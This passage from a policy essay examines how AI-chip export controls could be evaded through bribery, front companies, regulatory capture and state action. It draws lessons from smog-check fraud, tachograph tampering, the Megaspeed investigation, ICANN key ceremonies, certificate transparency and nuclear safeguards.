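where *P* is the chance of passing honestly and *V* is the expected cost of carrying on after a failure, including time and further fees. An owner with a 50% chance of failing, who expected a failure to cost another $60, would pay up to $30. A $20 bribe would be a bargain.

The 9.6% is probably an underestimate. The working paper applies it to owners of older cars, which had to pass the test to stay on the road. Owners who planned to cheat may have avoided the more honest centres, leaving those centres with cleaner cars. The model would then overestimate other cars' chances of passing honestly and count some bribed passes as genuine.

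In Mexico City, nothing tied an exhaust reading to a registration number. Chips sign their own answers, so the donor trick would be harder with them, but someone could still enter a false owner or purpose for a chip.

Oliva's statistical method would be difficult to apply to data-centre inspections because it drew on tests of 1.6 million vehicles, and a regulator might receive only a few hundred inspection reports a year. Investigators could still look for cruder signs of copying, such as the same photograph in reports on two data centres.

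Letting customers choose their inspector is more worrying for chips than for cars. The government licensed car inspection centres, made unannounced visits and required surveillance cameras, but a strict centre could still lose customers to a more lenient one nearby. A centre lost only a $16 fee when a car owner went elsewhere, but a large cloud company might provide a fifth of an inspection firm's income, so the firm would be reluctant to upset it.

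### What lorry drivers did to their recorders

European lorries carry a tachograph, which records speed, distance and working hours so that the authorities can catch drivers who work dangerously long shifts. In the 1990s most tachographs drew these records on a paper chart, and the driver had to write a name and the journey's starting point on it. Officials wanted to replace the charts with smartcards, and Anderson (1998), in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, examined whether this would reduce cheating.

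Anderson used a survey by the British Vehicle Inspectorate of 1,060 convictions, 854 of drivers and 206 of the companies that operated the lorries.

| Type of offence | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing procedures without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Tampering with the power supply, cables, sensor signal or seals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the recorder itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices and similar | under 1% | under 1% |

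In a common procedural fraud called "ghosting", a company made it look as if it had more drivers than it did. One driver would leave Dundee in Scotland while another left Southampton, on the south coast of England. They met halfway at Penrith, swapped lorries, put new charts in the tachographs and drove home. Each driver then had charts that suggested he had driven legally to Penrith and spent the night there. Both tachographs had worked properly, but the charts hid that each driver had driven for about ten hours.

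Some of the tampering also depended on corrupt fitters. The gearbox sensor had a wire seal that was supposed to break if anyone unscrewed the sensor, but drivers or operators bribed fitters to wind the wire the wrong way, so that it loosened instead. Corrupt fitters also set tachographs to show about 90% of the true speed. The share of offences involving a human channel was therefore probably higher than the 68% and 71% in the table.

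However, tampering may also have made up a larger share of all cheating than the table suggests, because only cheats who were caught were convicted. Only six convictions involved radio-controlled or similar devices, though intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread. A driver could use one to make the tachograph show a lower speed, then switch it off before the police looked. Investigators mostly caught tampering by comparing records, for example when a tachograph showed 600 km for a journey of about 800 km. Better tachographs did not necessarily reduce tampering. Convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold when electronic tachographs replaced mechanical ones.

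By January 2010, more than a third of lorries had digital tachographs, but the trade magazine Commercial Motor (2010) reported that ghosting remained common. It could now involve a phantom driver with a separate card. The most common form of tampering was putting a strong magnet beside the sensor in the gearbox.

Renting AI chips for a hidden customer resembles ghosting, because the chips may record their work perfectly but in the wrong customer's name.

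This study doesn't show that about 70% of attacks on chip controls would leave the hardware alone. A British driver who falsified a record typically faced a £200 fine and had little reason to pay for a laboratory to attack the hardware, but a company with 10,000 diverted chips might. Anderson expected some hardware attacks even among lorry operators, since one company with more than a dozen convictions had over 500 vehicles and could afford to attack better devices.

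### Who should choose and pay the checker

The Gujarat experiment is the best guide here because the researchers assigned the new system at random. It suggests that a cloud company shouldn't choose its own inspector or decide whether that inspector gets paid. The Taiwan case suggests that sales staff shouldn't run site visits either. An independent body, such as a regulator, could choose the inspector and pay the same fee whether the inspector approves or refuses a customer. The money could come from a charge on every chip sale.

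An inspection would add little to the price of the servers. The Next Web reported that B300 servers sell for about $1 million each in China, close to double the American price. At $500,000 each, roughly the American price, 130 servers would cost $65 million, and even a $100,000 inspection would add about 0.15%.

Sellers should still make their own checks, because they know the equipment and hear from a customer long before an inspector does. Both the seller and the chipmaker questioned Tommy Shad English's Thai orders, even though they stood to make money from them. But no one has alleged that English had an accomplice inside either company, and an outside inspector matters most when the buyer has an accomplice at the seller or the chipmaker.

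Random assignment would protect less against bribery if there were few inspectors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to join the experiment than it could use. If only three firms in a region could inspect a large AI data centre, the owner could get to know all three. Each might also hope to sell the owner other services later, so a fixed fee would not completely remove the conflict of interest.

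Government inspectors would not depend on the owner for work, but they might be poorly paid compared with the people they inspected. Their superiors might also want a sale approved, for example for the sake of good relations with the buyer's country.

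## Governments that grant exceptions or hold back enforcement

A clerk who approves a false application can let a few thousand chips run for the wrong customer, but a government can lawfully do the same for a whole country with one decision. Chips that need permits run for whoever the issuer approves, so a company with enough influence over the issuer doesn't have to bribe or deceive anyone, and better locks on the chips won't stop it. Influence can also keep officials from acting, for example when an agency receives an alert about missing chips and doesn't follow up.

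Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account, argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies may each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they pay for lawyers and political donations, while the millions of people who share the cost hardly notice it. In one test, Stigler found that American states in the early 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where railways relied on short journeys, for which lorries could compete.

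Stigler's theory fits AI chips imperfectly. The industries he described often wanted rules that kept competitors out, whereas Nvidia mostly wants fewer restrictions and faces well-organised opponents in Congress. But Nvidia knows more about its chips and customers than any official does, and a single BIS decision can be worth billions of dollars to it.

### The Megaspeed investigation

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed began as a subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as CEO of Nvidia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by 1 December 2026.

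The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gave the official account in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. According to the statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

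The statement doesn't mention Nvidia's own contacts with BIS that summer. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, described them under oath on 2 December 2026. The Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee summarised his evidence in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter had learned that Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer had met two senior Nvidia executives and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, and discussed a Singaporean government investigation into her. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and soon afterwards to Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. Kessler referred him to enforcement officials, who told him that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about a continuing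 investigation.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Teter emailed the agents in August 2025 and said Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. According to the report, the agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep strictly following procedure in the case. Some officials thought Nvidia's approach had broken procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

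YAC News, a small outlet that drew on other reports, makes a more serious allegation in *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). It says that investigators were told in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, a few weeks after Teter had phoned him. It says they were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The Commerce Department had not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia, or whether either order affected the case.

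Kessler did not answer reporters' questions about the instruction. A BIS spokesman said the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and a Commerce official said Kessler had not directed agents to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Megaspeed has promised to cooperate with American authorities, according to Scripps News' *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026).

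As YAC News acknowledges, the order of events doesn't show that the phone call led to the instruction. A careful agency might send all contact through one senior official to stop a company from lobbying individual agents. Prosecutors also have good reasons to ask another agency to pause, since its interviews could warn suspects or complicate a trial. But an official who must approve every contact can delay a case without refusing a request. A log of what the agents asked for and how long they waited for an answer would help show which happened here.

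Criticism has also come from inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate. Singapore asked the American authorities for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

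### Jensen Huang and the block on sales

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The relationship raised a conflict of interest because he ran the company that decided whether Megaspeed could buy more chips. Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November after deciding that he posed no national security risk, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

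China's government denies that Alice Huang was a spy and calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". No public evidence so far shows that Jensen Huang helped anyone divert chips. He testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Teter told the committees that Nvidia's review of Megaspeed had found no red flags, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia lawyer says company found no red flags in Megaspeed review* (2026). But he said that Nvidia had not physically checked every GPU there and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion.

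The committees asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, and he said that one "must consider the possibility". Even if that was the motive, asking about an investigation is different from helping to smuggle chips. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), the two committee chairmen say there are "real questions" about whether Jensen Huang had Nvidia act improperly for Megaspeed.

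Nvidia and the government also disagree about when the company stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026), Teter testified that he ordered the block in October 2025, four months later than the date in the joint statement. Nvidia's staff had gone to check Megaspeed's site in Malaysia, but Megaspeed told them they could not open the crates because the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection. Teter said he told Jensen Huang about the block straight away, but Huang testified that he learned of it "quite a bit later".

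Megaspeed could have bought a lot of equipment in four months. According to trade records cited by YAC News, it bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. At a steady rate, four months of purchases would have come to about $900 million. The true figure may be much lower, since Jensen Huang testified that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time of the block.

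The records also run past October 2025, so Megaspeed may still have been able to buy from other companies. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers about the block. A permit scheme would handle this better, because the issuer could refuse permits for all of Megaspeed's registered chips, whichever company had sold them.

But someone would still have to decide to refuse. BIS had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, so it did not need chip location data to know where to look. That data could have given investigators firmer evidence, though chips in unopened crates can't respond to a ping. Someone must also decide how many missing chips are too many. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

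### A small agency with a large job

BIS is small for its workload. As of 2025, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to CNAS. If that officer could visit 20 data centres a month and location checks raised doubts about 200, the visits would take ten months. A smuggler could use that time to move the chips again or invent a better explanation.

The joint statement gives a more favourable picture, reporting that prosecutors under the current administration have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations and that export-control penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the previous administration. These figures show that the government does bring cases, but they don't count the promising leads it has not pursued.

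A shortage of staff also makes political interference harder to recognise. An agency with 300 open cases and enough people for 50 has to neglect most of them, and a senior official who wants to protect one company may only need to leave its case in the backlog. On-chip controls would produce more leads, so without more investigators the backlog would grow.

Permits that expire would make delay less useful to a suspect. If a chip needed a new permit every month and the issuer withheld permits while a case was open, the chip could stop working even if the investigation stalled. That would press the agency to decide, but it would also penalize an innocent company when the agency was slow.

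### Approved sales of H200 chips

The US government has also chosen to let China buy some advanced chips. On 13 January 2026 BIS formalised a decision to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the Blackwell generation. BIS previously denied licence applications for these exports by default but now reviews them case by case, so a company that buys H200s under a licence is not circumventing export controls.

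*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions for exporting chips to China. Exports must not delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. The exporter must identify who will use the chips, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff.

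Some researchers estimate that these rules would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, about twice Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The H200s would have only about one and a half times the total computing power of the smuggled chips, because many of the smuggled chips were faster. The H200 figure is an upper limit, and actual sales may be much lower. Beijing has reportedly approved imports selectively and sometimes required companies to buy Chinese chips too.

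If H200s had carried a lock that kept them from running in China, the government could have removed it with a signed instruction, even if the lock had worked perfectly until then. Any technical limit lasts only as long as the decision behind it, and the next decision, whether to sell Blackwell chips to China, is already in dispute. The AI Overwatch Act would ban such sales, while Jensen Huang told the committees that they would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

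The way officials drew up the H200 conditions is closer to what worried Stigler. Teter testified that around early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions. To help Kessler, Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then explained the companies' position on a call between US government agencies. These buyers therefore got to comment on the checks they would have to pass, through a seller that wanted their business. Regulators do often consult companies to find out whether a rule is workable, and the government still made the final decision.

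Senator Richard Blumenthal has alleged that the H200 approval "bears every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme". A Senate subcommittee found that Nvidia committed $5 million to President Trump's ballroom project in October 2025 and paid another $20 million a few weeks later. Trump announced the H200 decision five weeks after the second payment. The timing is a reason to ask for records, as Blumenthal has done, but doesn't prove that the money affected the decision.

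Once the chips are in China, American officials have little power to enforce the conditions. Tang and Tran warn that buyers could redirect chips after import or hide the real users behind shell companies. A location check wouldn't help much if the approved company and the military user were in the same city. Permits could help if American officials could find out who was using the chips and were willing to cut off a customer whose purchases they had approved.

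### When a state seizes or shelters chips

A government can also defy the issuer openly. In 2022, after Western sanctions ended the leases on hundreds of foreign-owned airliners in Russia, the Russian government let its airlines register the planes there and keep flying them. The owners knew who had their planes and could often follow the flights online, but that didn't get the planes back.

A state that seized a data centre could likewise let every chip report its true location when checked. Permits would give the issuer more power than the aircraft owners had. Russian airlines could get spare parts through third countries, but only someone with the issuer's key could supply a valid permit, so the seized chips would stop working when their permits ran out.

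The state could then attack the hardware without having to hide or fear prosecution. At the $20,000 a chip assumed for the smuggling ring, altering 20,000 chips would cost about $400 million, compared with $500 million to buy them at $25,000 each. Diplomacy might cost the state less. If local hospitals and banks relied on the data centre, or the issuer's government wanted to keep a military base in the country, officials might renew the permits after all.

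Sheltering chips is less dramatic and easier to deny. A government might refuse visas to inspectors, or say that its own officials were already investigating. What Megaspeed reportedly told Nvidia's staff in Malaysia shows how useful such an explanation could be. However, Teter's account is second-hand and doesn't establish that Malaysia tried to protect anyone. BIS could refuse further exports to a country that sheltered chips, but this would punish honest buyers too.

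Countries that depend on American permits would also have a reason to look for other chips. Tang and Tran argue that tighter conditions can push a country towards computing power that it controls itself. An issuer that often switched off chips might eventually control fewer of them.

### Why officials need discretion

Writing the rules permanently into the hardware would prevent lobbying for exceptions, but it would also prevent officials from correcting their mistakes. In October 2022, BIS based its limits partly on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia soon designed a chip for China, the A800, that stayed just under the threshold, and BIS rewrote the rule a year later. If chipmakers had built the first threshold into their circuits, BIS could not have corrected its error until customers replaced the chips.

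Discretion also protects honest customers when, for example, a regulator confuses two companies with similar names or a damaged cable causes a location check to fail. The grace period in BIS's remote-access rule spares law-abiding operators from having to cut off customers overnight. A scheme without such allowances would do a lot of damage, and governments would probably abandon it after the first serious mistake.

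Officials who can make exceptions to correct errors can also make them as favours. An outsider can tell which has happened only by knowing who made the exception and on what grounds. In the Megaspeed case, the Commerce Department would have to say who told its investigators to go through Kessler, and why.

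## Safeguards against bribery, deception and collusion

A record of who granted an exception helps investigators afterwards, but a permit issuer would also want to make corrupt exceptions harder to grant. It could require several people to approve each one, publish its decisions, send independent inspectors to data centres, or reward employees who report bribery.

### Approval by several people

A *k*-of-*n* signing scheme requires at least *k* of *n* authorized people to sign. With three-of-five signing, one bribed official can't issue a permit alone, and permits can still be issued when two officials are absent.

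One method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the signing key itself. For *k* = 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each official gets a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but any two points determine the line. For larger *k*, the line becomes a curve:

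*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>k−1</sub>*x*<sup>k−1</sup>

Here *s* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Finding *s* takes *k* points. Real systems use whole numbers and remainders after division by a large prime. When the officials combine their points, one computer briefly holds the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this weakness because each official's device produces part of a signature and no computer ever has the complete key.

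Shared signing could protect the key custodians, the firmware release engineers and the licence desk. People couldn't approve every permit if there were two billion a day, as in Petrie's calculation, so they would instead approve changes to the list of permitted chips. The signing software would have to reject any change without enough signatures, because otherwise an administrator could edit the list alone.

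Suppose each person an attacker approaches has an independent 30% chance of reporting the attempt. The attacker then has a 70% chance of approaching one person without being reported, but only about a 17% chance (0.7<sup>5</sup>) of approaching five.

The extra bribes are a smaller obstacle. The insider in the earlier bribery example would want about $111,000 at a 10% risk of detection. If each of five such insiders added a separate 10% risk of exposing the whole group, each would face a 41% risk and want about $694,000. The bribes would total $3.5 million, which is still little compared with $250 million of chips.

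Requiring more signatures also causes delays. If five of seven signers must approve, signing stops when three are unavailable, and three signers can deliberately harm an honest customer by refusing to sign.

### When the approvers are not independent

The 17% figure assumes that the five people decide separately. If they are close friends who all do whatever the first one does, the attacker's chance stays at 70%. If they act together half the time and separately the other half, the chance is about 43%. At AT&T, Fahd asked his first recruit to bring in colleagues, and an employee doing that would presumably choose people who were unlikely to report him.

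Five signers who depend on the same executive for promotion may all approve a sale that the executive wants, even if no one bribes them. An issuer could reduce this risk by drawing its signers from a chipmaker, a regulator and an allied government, and letting each organisation appoint its own.

None of this stops five honest people from approving the same false lease if that is all they read. It would be better if one phoned the landlord, another asked the electricity company about the site's power supply, and a third checked the replies from chips already there.

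### How ICANN guards the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the address it receives, and trust in those signatures depends on a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, protects this key through its IANA service. Four times a year, staff and outsiders meet for a "key ceremony" at one of two guarded sites, in California and Virginia.

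IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people in four roles to reach and use the key. An administrator and a witness enter the safe room together, and two controllers open the safes. Three of seven "crypto officers" then unlock deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate the device holding the key. The officers don't work for ICANN, and each box also needs a second physical key, which IANA keeps, according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021).

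IANA says the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest. A rough calculation supports this. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Two people can fill each of the two controller jobs, so the chance that both jobs have at least one dishonest candidate is about 0.95%. If there is only one administrator and one witness, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.25%. Multiplying these gives about nine in 100 million.

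But multiplying the probabilities assumes that they are independent. If there were even one chance in 1,000 that a government could put irresistible pressure on everyone involved, the risk would be at least one in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

The outsiders also can't physically prevent ICANN from using the key. A participant in the 23rd ceremony explained on the Internet Society website that, in an emergency, staff would drill open the deposit boxes and tear open the tamper-evident bags inside. Part of the officers' job is to look for signs that someone has already done this.

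In February 2020, a safe used in the signing ceremonies for the DNS root key wouldn't open, and drilling it took about 20 hours, according to Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. The pandemic then kept the outside officers from travelling to the April ceremony. Four of them passed their credentials to IANA staff, so ICANN's own people held everything they needed to use the key. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the ceremony also signed nine months of material instead of three.

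ICANN streamed the ceremony online and was confident that the key remained secure. When a member of a technical mailing list objected that using the key without the outsiders present was bad for trust, Davies (2020), who ran IANA, replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that outside auditors and public scrutiny also gave people confidence. His answer was reasonable in an emergency, but a chip-permit issuer that sent out permits nine months in advance would give every undiscovered front company nine months of computing.

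An issuer could also copy the DNS's use of two keys. The root key is used to approve a second key for about three months, and Verisign uses that second key for daily signing. IANA doesn't let anyone help control both. A chip scheme could hold a similar ceremony to approve a key for the software that signs permits, though a thief who stole that key could still issue permits until its approval ran out.

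Key ceremonies are expensive, and extra sites would give ICANN more places to defend. The ceremonies also protect only the key. IANA states that DNS signatures don't identify the legal entity behind a domain name. Similarly, a chip issuer could guard its key perfectly and still sign permits for a front company.

### Public logs

A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, so an error at any one of them could let someone impersonate any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran.

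Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit their certificates to public logs. A log's operator computes one short fingerprint from all the entries. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the fingerprint, so outsiders can detect tampering by comparing fingerprints. Chrome and some other browsers reject certificates without signed promises from log operators to include them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. In 2015 Google found one for google.com that employees of the security company Symantec had issued without Google's permission.

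A log helps only if someone checks it. In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The earliest dated from February 2024. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them.

A public log of chip licences could list, for each licence, the number of chips, their owner, the data centre, the expiry date and the office that approved it. If chips rejected any licence without proof of logging, a corrupt administrator or a thief with the signing key would also have to corrupt the log's operator or leave an entry that matched no application. Eskom doesn't know how many illegal electricity tokens exist, but it could have counted them if its meters had accepted only logged tokens.

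A false application would produce an entry that looked ordinary, so someone would have to know the application was false to catch it. In the Taiwan case, an honest manager at Chief Telecom might have noticed an entry for 130 servers that the building couldn't power.

Publishing all this would reveal a lot that companies and governments now keep secret. Rivals could see how much computing power an AI developer was buying, and thieves would learn where valuable buildings are. Military customers would probably refuse to be listed. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US government already withholds shipping declarations from the public for commercial and security reasons.

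The issuer could instead publish only each permit's fingerprint and chip count, and show the full entry to the regulator and the landlord. Outsiders could still detect deleted entries and count permits, but a journalist or competitor could no longer spot a suspicious customer.

### Inspecting chip sites

Chip inspections could use the random assignment, central payment and repeat checks that cut false pollution reports in Gujarat. The regulator could pick an inspector at random the day before a visit and later send a different one to recount the chips. BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors, so it would first have to create one.

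The Super Micro indictment alleges that a defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection. In light of the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald want the company to name its representatives in advance so that inspectors can check their credentials. They also want inspectors to test that the machines work and examine the serial-number stickers for tampering. As a stronger check, inspectors could request a signed attestation of identity from a chip that is switched on.

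If a fifth of the chips are missing, an inspector needs a random sample of 14 to have a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If only 2% are missing, the inspector needs a sample of 149. With attestation, the inspector could query every chip in the building. If the replies also went straight to the regulator, a bribed inspector would find it harder to hide a shortfall.

An owner with two data centres might move servers from one to the other between visits, so inspectors should check both on the same day. Inspectors would also need access to buildings that companies and governments prefer to keep private, and some owners would refuse or demand long notice.

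### Seals, cameras and accounts in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses accounts, seals and cameras to check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material. The basic calculation would work for chips too:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends away 300, it should have 11,700. If inspectors find 11,500, the owner has to explain the other 200.

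Nuclear accountants have to allow for measurement error because a plant can't weigh tonnes of powder perfectly. Chips are easier to count, but a false scrap certificate would make the accounts balance even when a chip was missing. The regulator would therefore have to check removals from stock as carefully as the stock itself.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container. Seals would suit crates of new chips, which can't answer pings on the way to a data centre, and retired chips awaiting destruction. They would be a nuisance on working servers, which technicians need to open for repairs.

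The IAEA puts some of its cameras in tamper-indicating housings. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a system that surrounds guarded items with a "laser curtain", so a cheat has to fool its scanners as well as the cameras. They suggest positioning the cameras in a data centre so that each is in view of another. This would protect better against an owner who fakes a video feed than against a corrupt official who watches the recordings.

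Even good checks at declared sites can miss secret sites. Avellar and Grunewald say the IAEA's reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a broader range of information about each country. Ansari mentions infrared imaging and electricity use as ways to find undeclared data centres that might hold smuggled chips, but power consumption alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation.

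### Rewards for reporting smuggling

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, proposed by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay people who report export violations to BIS. According to Lawfare, they would receive 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, as well as confidentiality and protection from retaliation. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* explains that the government would have to collect a fine of more than $1 million for informants to be paid, but that they wouldn't need to be US citizens. Including non-citizens matters because many potential witnesses work in Asia.

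BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. A $100 million shipment could therefore lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20 million to $60 million, which might compete with almost any bribe.

Rewards would work especially well alongside *k*-of-*n* signing. If they raised each person's chance of reporting an approach from 30% to 50%, the attacker's chance of recruiting one person without being reported would fall from 70% to 50%. The chance of recruiting five people this way would fall from 17% to 3%.

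The fines may be hard to collect. IAPS's *Issue Brief* notes that smuggling often seems to involve small resellers, in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, that may have no American presence and too little money to pay. A guaranteed minimum reward would help, though it would also attract more weak or malicious reports. Someone hoping for a percentage might wait for the smuggling to grow before reporting it. An employee who has been deceived doesn't know there is anything to report.

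The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. A House committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). In June, the House version's sponsor proposed an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, to add it to what appears to be the defence bill. But Faisal does not list it among the three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to add by 4 December.

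### Layers of checks

In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald assess ten checks that they think the government and industry could introduce within about a year. They rate how hard each would be for smugglers and other violators to evade.

| What the check covers | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | On-site inspections, random return requests, pings | Fixed-camera inspections, guided video tours | Tracing shipping documents |
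| Who the buyer is | None | Stricter customer checks, audits of those checks | None |
| What customers do with the chips | None | Audits of the computing power each customer gets | Comparing declared use with the customer's business |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results. All three "high" ratings are for location checks. A front company with a real data centre could pass these, so the regulator would have to catch it with other checks, which a sophisticated buyer may be able to evade.

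Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods require some trust in the exporter or the chip's owner, who could provide false documents. An exporter could also avoid an audit by not reporting that a customer had bought enough chips to require one. Avellar and Grunewald propose software that compares the exporter's reports with its licences and shipping records to find customers missing from the reports.

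One argument for using several checks is that each makes cheating harder and that the effect compounds. Suppose three checks would catch a false buyer with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. If the checks are independent, the buyer passes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. If all three rely on the same forged lease, and a forgery good enough for the strictest check also passes the others, the buyer's chance of passing rises to 50%. Adding checks therefore helps most when they use evidence from different people or from the chips themselves.

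### How chips could reduce reliance on people

A chip can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what its owner says. Software can verify a signed reply and send it to several organisations at once, without relying on a salesperson's judgment of the customer's honesty. In the Super Micro case, missing replies might have signalled a problem about two months before the August audit. Avellar and Grunewald also think that large language models could do much of the document review. Bribes wouldn't work on a model, but a false application that deceived it once could probably do so again.

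On-chip controls could also force conspirators to recruit more people. Suppose a scheme now needs three insiders at a server maker, and would need five more at an outside permit desk. If each has a 30% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody does falls from 34% to 6%. An attacker who deceives the permit desk doesn't need to recruit its staff, but would have to repeat the deception. If a different reviewer examined new evidence each month and had a 10% chance of noticing the fraud, a front company would have a 28% chance of going undetected for a year.

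This is a good case for on-chip controls, provided the extra people are independent and the reviewers look at new evidence. The five extra people provide little protection if a manager at the chipmaker can overrule the permit desk, and 12 reviews are hardly better than one if renewal is automatic whenever the paperwork looks the same as last month's.

Permits would also let the people who control the keys shut down an honest company's data centre by withholding its permits, which nobody can do with today's chips. A blackmailer might find this more profitable than unlocking chips for smugglers, and a government might use it in a trade dispute.

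Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 million chips need permits from one issuer to run, and that this requirement keeps 200,000 diverted chips a year from running. If wrongly shutting down one chip does as much harm as letting one diverted chip run, the scheme does more harm than good once the yearly chance of someone shutting down all 10 million exceeds 2%. If shutting down a chip does ten times as much harm, because hospitals and banks rely on some of them, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Separate keys for different groups of chips would reduce the damage from any one theft, but the issuer would have more keys to guard.

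Location checks carry much less of this risk, because a corrupt administrator could hide a missing chip or falsely accuse an honest customer but couldn't turn anyone's chips off. The checks would still flag some lies early, and some conspiracies would need more people. Permits would do more to stop smuggled chips from running, but they need much stronger safeguards around the issuer, including signers from outside the organisation and a log that its own staff can't alter.
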